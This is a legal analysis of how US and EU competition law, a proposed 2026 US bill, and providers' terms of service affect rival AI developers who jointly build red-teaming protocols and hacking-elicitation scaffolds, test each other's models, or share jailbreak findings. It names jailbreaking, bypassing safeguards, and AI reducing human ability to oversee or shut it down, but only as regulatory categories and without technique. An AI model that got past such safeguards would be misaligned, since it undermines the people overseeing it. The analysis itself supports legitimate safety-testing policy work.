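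The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, after the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 in favour. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), their reasons were that the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked creating safe harbours "that have no basis in antitrust statutes". The law firm ArentFox Schiff says the agencies had already withdrawn their safe harbours for information sharing in 2023.

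The withdrawal did not change the Sherman Act or the 1993 statute. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies cautioned that it also did not change how they would examine collaborations. Felstead doubts that the old safety zones would have helped frontier developers much. Three leading developers would easily exceed a 20% share, and they might disagree with the agencies about which competitors' research was a close substitute. Developers did lose an official explanation that their lawyers could cite, and the agencies are now considering a replacement.

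### Why product improvement helps and a safety purpose may not

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule in the society's code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The rule stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to cheap, careless designs, and that people might die when bridges or buildings failed.

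The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether competition made buildings more dangerous. Congress had chosen competition, so companies could not use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself was harmful. They could defend an agreement only by its effects on competition. But the Court left room for ethical rules that help competition work, such as a rule against deceptive bids.

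Under the decision, only some safety benefits of joint elicitation research count. If customers can use better tests to learn which models they can trust, they can compare products more accurately, which benefits competition. For a buyer who wants an agent that won't leak its files, a safer agent is a better product. But if the main benefit is that criminals can't use a model to shut down a hospital, a court might well refuse to count it, however large it is. The hospital may never have bought anything from the developer, and preventing the attack does nothing for competition among AI companies.

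A scaffold that makes coding agents more reliable directly benefits the developers' customers. The commercial overlap that makes joint elicitation research look suspicious as a safety project can therefore strengthen its legal defence. Partners who tell a court that their work has no commercial value would give up one of their best arguments.

The overlap can also count against the developers. If a method matters to their products, competition over that method matters too, and a plaintiff can argue that the partners have stopped competing to improve it. By contrast, rivals who write a set of questions about pathogens together give up very little competition, because nobody competes to sell the best set.

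Antitrust experts disagree about how far the 1978 decision goes. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) collected experts' answers on whether rivals who coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection. One thought the decision arguably stops agencies from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Both were answering a question about slowing down, which conflicts with competition much more than joint testing does.

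### The promises that create the risk

Joint research most often becomes a competition problem because of promises that partners add to it. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, which had been cooperating for years on devices to reduce air pollution. The work had a public health purpose and the companies shared what they learned, but the government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and to delay installing them. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

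An AI company could similarly promise not to use a powerful scaffold in its products, to release an agent later than it otherwise would, or to withhold a method from outsiders. The 1993 Act treats these promises differently, as the table shows for partners building a scaffold together.

| Promise | Position under the 1993 Act | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not to pass on secret code that another partner contributed | Covered if reasonably needed to prevent misappropriation | Low |
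| Not to license the joint scaffold to outsiders | Probably covered, because the Act allows partners to decide on licences for their joint results | Depends on how much outsiders need it |
| Not to license scaffolds that each partner built alone | Excluded unless needed to prevent misappropriation | High |
| Not to do separate research on scaffolds | Excluded unless needed to prevent misappropriation | High |
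| Not to sell an agent with the scaffold before an agreed date | Excluded | High, and possibly illegal per se |

An excluded promise loses the Act's protection, but it is not automatically illegal. Without that protection, a court could hold it illegal per se if it amounted to a bare restriction on output, and a successful plaintiff could collect treble damages.

This creates a difficulty for developers who want to limit a joint project to safety. The Forum's members, for example, have agreed to use shared information for safety work, not for improving their products. Such a promise is easy to defend when it protects a contributor. If one company lends its scaffold to two rivals for testing only, the rivals can still sell everything they could have sold before, and the owner can still use the scaffold in its own products. Without the promise, the owner would probably not have shared the scaffold.

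The same wording is much riskier if it binds every partner. If all three companies, including the one that invented the scaffold, agree to keep it out of their products, customers lose an improvement they would have received. If the partners said they wanted to avoid speeding up AI development, their defence would be close to the one that failed for the engineers in 1978.

### Three projects under American law

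Suppose three leading developers consider three projects. In the first, their testing teams write a protocol for eliciting hacking abilities, covering, for example, token budgets, transcript reading and spurious failures. In the second, they build a scaffold and release the code for anyone to use. In the third, they build the same scaffold but keep it to themselves. Such a project is easy to imagine because OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety issues in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

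The protocol carries the least risk. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to show that shared advice about reading transcripts raised prices. Felstead thinks the 1993 Act would probably cover the joint design of red-teaming protocols. The danger would come if the companies also agreed not to release any model until it passed the protocol, because they would then be agreeing on when to sell their products as well as how to test them.

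The open scaffold affects products more, but much of that effect is beneficial. Smaller developers and customers get a free tool they can improve. A start-up that sells scaffolds might lose business, but antitrust law protects competition and not particular competitors, and customers generally gain from a free alternative. A plaintiff could still argue that the three companies would otherwise have built three different scaffolds and pushed one another to improve them. The partners could answer this by letting each company continue its own research, use other scaffolds and add private improvements to the shared one.

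Keeping the scaffold among three leaders is riskier, though courts would probably still apply the rule of reason. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat a retailer's expulsion from a purchasing cooperative as illegal per se without proof that the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete.

Whether outsiders need the scaffold depends on what it contains. Excluded rivals could probably build a good substitute for an ordinary scaffold, as Hu and colleagues did when they imitated commercial ones. A scaffold that included thousands of records of successful attacks and a model fine-tuned on them would be much harder to replace. If buyers of security software came to expect the performance such a scaffold provides, the three partners could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else.

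The partners could reasonably argue in their defence that they might not invest in the scaffold if every rival could use it for free, and that criminals might misuse a public version. But the plaintiff could point to less restrictive alternatives. The partners could sell licences to other developers, which would pay them for their investment, or let vetted testers use the scaffold without receiving its code. The risk of criminal misuse is a good reason not to publish a hacking tool, but a much weaker reason to deny it to another established developer that can keep it secure.

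### The same projects under European law

Article 101(1) of the EU's founding treaties prohibits agreements that restrict competition, either by their object or by their effect. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it
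- the agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question

These rules apply to American and other foreign companies with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover (Hua and Belfield, 2021, *AI & Antitrust*).

Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many research agreements. As under American law, the exemption doesn't depend on whether the research is about safety, and Felstead quotes a passage that lists new or improved products among the expected benefits to consumers. But if the partners already compete, their combined market share generally can't exceed 25%. All partners must have full access to the final results, and the agreement must not limit output or stop a partner from doing its own research in the same field after the project ends.

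Three leading developers would probably have a combined share above 25% in any market that covers frontier models or coding agents. They would then lose the automatic exemption, but their project would not become illegal. They would have to assess for themselves whether it complies with Article 101, and they could not file a notification to reduce potential damages, as they could in the United States.

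The protocol would probably raise few competition concerns. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission treats research far from the market as rarely harmful. It also views standards favourably if anyone affected can help write them, the procedure is transparent, and compliance is voluntary. A protocol that three companies wrote in private wouldn't meet the first condition, but the companies could invite other developers to comment before adopting it.

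For the open scaffold, the partners could point to technical progress and to consumers who can use the code for free. The private scaffold would be harder to defend if few companies could build a substitute. The partners would then have to show that secrecy was indispensable, which would be as difficult in the EU as in the US because they could sell licences instead.

Information exchange is probably where European law is stricter. Under the Court of Justice's decision in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), courts presume that a company that stays in the market uses what it learns from a competitor, and even one meeting can be a violation. In all three projects, engineers could discuss prompts, code and failed experiments as far as the work requires. If someone mentioned that an unreleased agent would launch in May at half the current price, every company in the meeting could have a legal problem,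 even if nobody replied.

The most useful European precedent again concerns cars. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, at regular technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission told the companies that other parts of their cooperation raised no concerns, including the joint development of a software platform for controlling the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

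A safety purpose may carry slightly more weight in Europe. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. But in *European Superleague* (2023), the Court held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Developers who agreed to withhold an improvement could therefore face much the same difficulty as in the United States.

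### What lawyers have written about joint evaluations

Much of the legal writing on AI safety cooperation concerns coordinated pauses, where the antitrust risk is greatest. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) also gives pauses the most attention, but it lists the joint development of standardised evaluations among the forms of cooperation that could improve safety. Felstead doubts that joint red-teaming, sharing incident reports or jointly developing models for safety tests would raise serious concerns, and thinks courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. He thinks companies may avoid these kinds of cooperation anyway, because even a case they expect to win would take time and money and damage their reputations.

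He also suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. This is possible, but each company also had an obvious commercial reason to hide its unreleased models from its closest rival. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats the suggestion in its comments to the American agencies, but it cites Felstead, so this is not independent evidence.

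The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, also lists coordination on safety testing among the AI collaborations it considers often good for competition. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests. Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of AI cooperation under European competition law, including information exchange and standard-setting, and concluded that carefully structured versions should not raise serious concerns. They wrote before the Commission revised its research rules in 2023 and before elicitation had much commercial value.

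An article in ProMarket warns that an alliance of large companies risks violating section 1 by sharing sensitive information and best practices, even if its members mean well. The warning is fair if members share whatever they like, but a project with a written scope and no discussion of prices or release dates would give a plaintiff much less to base a case on.

None of these writers examines the hardest case for elicitation research, a scaffold that partners build together and could also sell. No US or EU court or competition authority has published a ruling on joint elicitation work.

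## The 2026 proposals to protect safety collaboration

Existing antitrust law would probably permit most joint testing, but companies can't be sure of winning if someone sues. On July 23, 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to reduce this uncertainty. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt rivals from antitrust law when they share information, software or data to deal with certain AI security risks. It covers testing but doesn't mention elicitation. Unlike existing law, it makes a company's purpose decisive, so a developer that also wants a better product could lose the protection.

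Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored the House version. It has not become law. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists no action on the Senate bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists none on the House bill after its referral on the day it was introduced. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill, where they had secured a narrow AI exemption earlier in the year, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

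### What the bill would protect

The bill covers six risks:

- that China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- that AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- that AI disrupts critical infrastructure or makes its operators lose control of it
- that AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down
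- that AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- that intruders gain access to AI in a way that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Most dangerous-capability evaluations concern at least one of these. The bill would let companies "provide or exchange information or assistance" to identify, evaluate or test for a covered risk, among other purposes. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel. A developer could therefore lend a rival its hacking scaffold, send it records of successful attacks, or have its engineers work with the rival's testers. A joint study of how well agents prepare tax returns would not qualify.

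Companies could share in this way without a written contract or advance notice, whereas the 1993 research statute limits damages only after a filing. An engineer who found a jailbreak could warn a competitor the same night. Companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division only if they agreed to delay or limit AI.

The protection applies only if companies act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. A company that receives help must use it for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. The protection for sharing doesn't cover fixing prices, dividing markets, boycotting competitors, or exchanging price or cost information.

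The exemption is an affirmative defence, which a company raises after someone sues. The company must prove that it more likely than not had the required purpose. If it fails, its conduct isn't automatically illegal, but it must defend itself under ordinary antitrust law. The exemption could save a developer from losing a case but not necessarily from the expense of fighting one. It would have no effect on European competition law.

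A company that proves its purpose could still face an injunction, but the Attorney General would have to show that the cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, if a developer gives its hacking scaffold to two rivals, thieves have three companies to target instead of one. The government would have to show that this danger outweighs the benefit of better testing at all three companies.

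### A method that also improves products

Despite its name, the exclusive-purpose test allows some mixed motives. An action passes if no more than "an insubstantial part" of it is for other purposes. The bill doesn't define "insubstantial."

Suppose engineers from two companies spend 1,000 hours building a hacking scaffold, 970 of them helping the agent find flaws and 30 making it cheaper for customers to run. A court might well consider the 30 hours insubstantial. If the engineers spent 300 hours on changes for customers, the companies would find it much harder to argue that this work was insubstantial.

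It is harder to judge a project in which engineers spend all 1,000 hours on testing but the scaffold also improves a product. The bill's definition concerns purposes, so a commercial benefit that nobody sought should not defeat the exemption. But a court would probably infer the companies' purpose from what they knew and did. If both companies sold security agents and planned from the start to put the scaffold into them, they could hardly call testing the project's exclusive purpose. They would have a better case if they had not expected the benefit and kept the scaffold out of their products.

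This is awkward for companies because product improvements can help their defence under existing law. A developer could argue both that it built the scaffold only for testing and that customers benefited from the result. These arguments are compatible, since the first is about purpose and the second is about effects. But an internal email in which staff celebrate how many customers the scaffold will win would support the second argument and damage the first.

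### Why a finding may pass when a scaffold does not

A finding usually has few uses besides safety, so a company can easily explain why it shared one, but a reusable scaffold may have hundreds of other uses. The table applies the test to five things that developers might share. No court has interpreted the bill, so the last column is a prediction.

| What a developer shares | What else the recipient could do with it | Likely result under the exclusive-purpose test |
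|---|---|---|
| A warning that its model can break into well-defended servers | Put more effort into its own hacking agent | Pass |
| A test score, with the token budget and number of attempts | Compare its products with the developer's | Pass, if the report leaves out prices and costs |
| Questions about making a pathogen more dangerous | Very little that is lawful | Pass |
| A hacking scaffold | Sell it to security firms | Uncertain |
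| A general scaffold for long tasks | Improve almost any agent it sells | Fail, without strong evidence that only testers would use it |

Sharing findings can still reveal cost information, which the bill doesn't protect. Evaluators may report the cost of each successful attack to show whether a criminal could afford it. If one developer tells another that its unreleased agent needs $50 of computing per success, it has arguably shared cost information. Partners could report tokens instead of dollars, although token counts also give clues about prices.

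With a scaffold, the result would depend on whether the owner shared the code. If the owner kept the code and ran the tests itself, it would share only a finding. If it sent the code, both companies would need to show why the rival needed it, for example because the rival trains new models too often to wait for the owner to test each one.

Partners might try to settle the matter by promising to keep a jointly built scaffold out of all their products. The promise would be good evidence of their purpose, but it would also limit what they sell, so the bill's protection for sharing might not cover it. The companies might have to rely on the bill's separate protection for agreements to limit AI, and notify the Justice Department before making the promise.

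### What separation inside a company could show

A recipient could meet the requirement for internal controls by keeping a shared method within its testing team. It could store the code where only testers can open it, log every access, and record the project's purpose before work starts. The bill requires controls that "limit the extent" of other uses, so a company would not necessarily lose its protection over one mistake.

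Suppose a company receives a partner's scaffold in March, and in June its own coding agent gains a similar way of managing memory. A plaintiff would say the company copied the feature. The company could answer with access logs showing that no product engineer opened the code, and with design notes from January showing that its engineers had already thought of the feature. But if the lead tester moved to the product team in April, the logs would be much less convincing, because they can't show what the tester remembered.

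Separation could also make the tests worse by cutting testers off from the post-training teams that the Frontier Model Forum advises them to work with. A company could preserve much of the benefit of that contact by having product engineers give testers their best tools without ever seeing what the partner contributed. Testers could still combine the partner's scaffold with the company's own tools, but the company's best engineers couldn't improve the scaffold.

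Small developers would find it harder to separate safety testing from product work. A start-up with five engineers may need the same people to test its model and improve its product. Smaller companies outside the Forum could use the bill, which Just Security presents as an advantage, but a court would have to decide what "reasonable" controls mean for a company that can't afford a separate testing team. Lagging developers may have the most to learn from a shared elicitation method and the most difficulty proving that they used it only for safety.

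The controls apply to each recipient separately. If a developer shares a scaffold in good faith and the recipient secretly puts it into a product, the bill's wording suggests that the recipient would lose its protection but the sender might keep its own. But in a joint project every partner both sends and receives, so each would need its own controls.

### The agencies' request for comments

The Justice Department and the FTC could also reduce the uncertainty without Congress. In 2026 they asked for public comments on replacing the collaboration guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024. According to Just Security, those asking for guidance on cooperation over AI security included:

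- the research organisation RAND
- the Council on Strategic Risks
- Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute
- Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center
- the Competitive Enterprise Institute
- the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the bill's sponsors

These requests were about AI security in general. Joint safety testing would fall within that subject, but if the advice merely approved of "safety testing", developers would still not know whether they could share a scaffold that also improves their products. They would need worked examples, such as one company lending another its scaffold for testing only.

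The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security cooperation by early August 2026. In November, most of the antitrust experts on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel would still have welcomed such guidance.

The agencies have solved a similar problem before. In April 2014, after lawyers had warned companies against sharing information about cyberattacks with competitors, the agencies announced that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of this kind. In December 2015, Congress passed a statute that protects such sharing, and the 2026 bill borrows the statute's central wording. According to Just Security, the statute probably did not greatly change what companies were allowed to do, but it made the law much clearer.

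Guidance is weaker than a statute. It describes how federal enforcers interpret the law, but it doesn't stop customers from suing or state officials from bringing claims under state law. For example, private users brought the September 2026 lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, and a favorable FTC statement would not have prevented it.

Developers can also ask the antitrust agencies about a particular project. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters, and one stressed that the department would have to answer promptly. But according to Just Security, the letters often take months. That is far too slow for a jailbreak warning, but companies planning a large joint scaffold could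 probably wait.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Courts generally allow this when a state clearly authorises the conduct and actively supervises it. For a joint elicitation project, state officials might have to check who receives the scaffold and how they use it, which would take more technical skill than most states have.

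### The dispute over slowing down

Most of the public reaction has concerned cooperation to slow AI development rather than joint safety research. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate it.

A few days later, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies work together. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration also called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption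 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Joint testing differs from a slowdown because each company can still release its model whenever it likes. Customers have as many products to choose from after two developers share a hacking test, but they get nothing new from either company for six months if the two agree to wait that long. The "moat-digging" criticism, like the lawsuit, is about slowdowns, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat joint elicitation research.

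Ferguson's reasoning could still apply to some testing projects. If a law required every developer to test its models as thoroughly as the leaders do, and only the leaders' private scaffold could meet that standard, a start-up would have to license the scaffold from its competitors or stay out of the market. A protocol open to anyone wouldn't create this problem.

Ferguson's views have mattered more since October, when President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists him among its vice chairs. In August, he said that competition among model developers already looked healthy (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). But the administration doesn't oppose all coordination. In April, it promised to help companies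 work together against distillation.

The bill would protect agreements to delay AI as well as information sharing, so opponents of a slowdown have a reason to reject all of it, including the part that would cover joint testing. Congress could avoid this by passing the protection for information sharing separately.

The Chamber's panel was also answering a question about slowdowns, and most of its members opposed a formal exemption. One wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, and another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. A third preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That reason applies well to elicitation, because a method that only testers use this year may be in every coding agent next year.

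### The arguments over dual-use methods

Supporters of the bill can argue that commercial overlap is a reason to protect joint testing. Methods for eliciting hacking abilities also improve security products, so a law that protected only methods without commercial value would give developers the least help with one of the dangers they most need to measure. The "insubstantial part" wording leaves some room for such methods, and a court could check the internal controls rather than rely only on the companies' promises.

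Supporters of the proposals also argue that legal uncertainty alone prevents useful work. In a one-page summary of the bill, Senator Schiff's office (2026) lists testing among the kinds of collaboration that this uncertainty discourages. The office's announcement quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said that legal protection would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument for more openness about findings, but a weaker one for sharing scaffolds, which companies would still have a commercial reason to keep secret.

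Opponents can reply that a company's stated purpose is hard to disprove, because the companies write the project plans, keep the access logs and employ most of the witnesses. Three leading companies could begin a testing project in good faith, learn a great deal from one another's code and all release better agents a year later, while start-ups outside the project fall further behind. The bill makes the companies prove their purpose, but a plaintiff might struggle to challenge well-kept records. The bill also doesn't require partners to share a method with anyone else, although its protection for sharing excludes boycotts and attempts to monopolise a market.

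Some opponents distrust the companies' motives but still want them to talk about safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks.

The opponents' best argument is that an exemption is unnecessary for harmless cooperation and undeserved for harmful cooperation. Miller and several of the Chamber's experts think existing law already leaves room for genuine safety work. Supporters can answer that companies need to know which kind of cooperation they are planning before they start, and that lawyers need time to work this out. This answer is convincing for an urgent finding, which may be worthless by the time the lawyers finish, but much weaker for a six-month scaffold project, whose partners can use the 1993 statute instead. The bill would therefore probably help most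 with sharing warnings, jailbreaks and weapons questions, and least with sharing the scaffolds that rivals would most like to use in their products.

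## Contract terms that restrict benchmarking and competitive use

Rivals who test each other's models can obey competition law and still break a contract. A company that uses a competitor's model through an API has to accept the competitor's terms of service, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit what competitors may do with their models. Three kinds of contract term could each block a different stage of elicitation research.

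| Term | What it forbids | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing tests | Publishing benchmark results without the seller's consent | Reporting a score and how testers got it |
| Ban on competitive use | Using a service to build a rival product | Testing a competitor's model while developing one's own model or scaffold |
| Ban on training with outputs | Training another model on the service's answers | Fine-tuning on transcripts, such as records of successful attacks |

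Suppose a company runs its private hacking scaffold on a rival's model, which solves 64 out of 100 tasks. A ban on publishing test results would stop the company from announcing the score. A ban on competitive use might stop it from running the test if it wanted to know how far its own agent had fallen behind. A ban on training with outputs would stop it only from fine-tuning its own model on the 64 successful attacks.

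### David DeWitt's benchmark and Oracle's response

Bans on publishing test results come from the database industry. David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin in the early 1980s, developed one of the first parallel database systems there (Dyck, 2002, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*). DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that no standard database test existed in 1981, and that tests designed for one application were hard to understand. His team wanted a test to measure the speedup of their system, DIRECT, and compare it with other systems.

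The researchers also tested commercial databases, and Oracle's did unusually badly. Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* repeats hearsay that Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, tried to get DeWitt fired and stopped Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates. Oracle did add a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmarks, and many other database companies copied it. Such terms are now called DeWitt clauses.

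Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) blames these clauses for the many studies that compare anonymous systems. A buyer can learn from such a study that one product is twice as fast as another, but not which product is faster.

Some newer companies never adopted the clause or have given it up. Small Datum (2021), a database blog, found no such clause in the terms of MongoDB Atlas, CockroachDB, TimescaleDB or Altinity. Databricks, which sells data software, replaced its clause in 2021 after publishing a test in which it did much better than its competitor Snowflake. Anyone may now publish benchmarks of Databricks if they let Databricks publish benchmarks of their products.

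Amazon's cloud business already had a similar rule. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes terms under which customers who benchmark Amazon's services let Amazon test theirs, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in the customers' own terms. A company whose terms restrict benchmarking (a DeWitt clause) therefore couldn't publish tests of Amazon's services without letting Amazon test its own.

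### New York's case against Network Associates

Network Associates, which sold McAfee security software, barred buyers from disclosing benchmark results without its written approval, a ban that a court considered in 2003. *Discussing crap* (Bradner, 2003) reports that the company also had a rule about reviews, and *Standing up for free speech* (Virus Bulletin, 2003) quotes it: "The customer will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent".

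New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Network Associates in 2002. The suit alleged that the company had used the rule to try to make the magazine Network World retract a negative review of its Gauntlet firewall, as *N.Y. accuses software maker of censorship* reported.

Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state in January 2003. According to Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, she found the ban unenforceable and required the company to remove it. She also found its wording deceptive, because it suggested that "rules and regulations" outside the contract prohibited unauthorised reviews. Bowman (2003), in *Court*, adds that she had not yet ruled on damages.

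Lawyers disagree about why the ban was unenforceable. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) gives a narrow reason, that the notice was separate from the software's licence agreement. The Princeton post says the court did not explain this part of its decision.

On either account, the court did not hold that every DeWitt clause is illegal. A seller could put a clearly worded ban in the licence itself, without implying that reviewers would break the law. The New York Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name, so its decision also doesn't bind courts in other states. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) called the decision novel and said it should put software sellers on notice. The decision would help an AI company less than an ordinary customer, because a company whose lawyers read the contract can hardly claim that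 the wording deceived it.

### The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's services agreement for business customers is dated May 1, 2025. Anthropic's commercial terms date from June 17, 2025, and were still in force on October 21, 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives November 12, 2026, as the effective date of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to all its customers. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* include changes from February 2026.

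| Seller | Competing products | Training on outputs | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans using outputs to develop competing AI models | Allows in-house classifiers and fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models | Has no rule on benchmarks, but bans bypassing safety measures |
| Anthropic | Bans using the service to build a competing product, unless Anthropic approves | Bans training any AI model without authorisation, except through Anthropic's fine-tuning service | Bans jailbreaking without authorisation |
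| Google Cloud | Bans using AI services or outputs to develop a similar or competing product | Bans creating or improving similar models, except through Google's own fine-tuning and distillation features | Allows customers to publish benchmarks under certain conditions |

Small differences in wording can determine whether these terms cover elicitation work such as building scaffolds. OpenAI's rule is about competing *models*, and a scaffold is not a model, so a company that used GPT to help write a rival coding scaffold might not break it. Under Anthropic's terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", and a scaffold sold to customers is clearly a product. Anthropic also forbids helping anyone else do this, so an outside evaluator could break the rule by building the scaffold for one of Anthropic's competitors.

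Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly forbid using the service to develop competing models.

The bans on training also differ in whom they affect. METR sells no models, so OpenAI's rule against developing competing ones would rarely restrict it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers training any AI model, which could stop METR from running a useful experiment. For example, METR would need Anthropic's authorisation to fine-tune an open-weight model on Claude's successful attacks to test whether criminals could copy Claude's hacking skill this way.

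Fine-tuning the tested model itself is easier, because each of the three companies makes an exception for customers who use its own fine-tuning service, where it offers one. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow this if the customer trains solely for its own use of the service. An evaluator is still limited to the fine-tuning the company offers, as METR was when it tested GPT-4.

Safety testers often have to get past a model's refusals, so rules against bypassing safeguards may hinder them more than any of the three bans. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and a customer who breaks this rule loses the agreement's protection against claims for lost profits. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its authorisation.

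Google Cloud has the most detailed rules on benchmarks. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *DeWitt Clause*, quotes an earlier version that required written consent before publication. The current version lets customers publish if they include "all necessary information to replicate the Tests" and allow Google to test the customers' own products. Customers may not publish any tests of two specific network security products.

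The replication rule makes sense for an ordinary speed test, but it works poorly for dangerous-capability evaluations. Suppose an evaluator uses a private scaffold to test whether Gemini, running on Google Cloud, can break into servers. Under the standard terms, the evaluator could publish the score only if it also published the scaffold, and the scaffold could help criminals and competitors. To publish the score alone, it would have to ask Google for a special agreement.

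Google's customers also can't let a third party run the tests, and they need Google's written consent to test on behalf of a very large cloud provider. An evaluator working for Microsoft or Amazon, which are both very large cloud providers and members of the Frontier Model Forum, would probably need that consent.

Sellers may also see what their competitors are testing. Anthropic can designate models as "Covered Models" and may keep and review everything customers send to them, even if it had promised a customer not to store data. Its staff may therefore read the secret hacking tasks a rival uses to test a Covered Model.

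### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude

According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced on August 1, 2025, that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API for violating its terms. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty objected that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5 launched.

WIRED, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI staff compared Claude with OpenAI's models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

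OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was an industry-standard way to measure progress and improve safety. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Nulty said OpenAI would keep API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". The companies published their joint evaluation later that month.

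The public statements do not specify how OpenAI's staff used Claude Code. Anthropic's terms plainly forbid using it to build a competing product, which would include writing software for GPT-5. If staff only compared its work with GPT-5's, it is much less clear that they broke the terms.

Suppose OpenAI gives Claude and GPT the same 500 messages from users who mention self-harm. Claude responds well to 480 of them and GPT to 450. OpenAI's engineers study the difference and retrain GPT until it also responds well to 480. Then they do the same with 500 coding tasks. Most people would call the first project safety research and the second product development, but both use Claude's results to improve a competing product. Anthropic's terms, read literally, could prohibit both.

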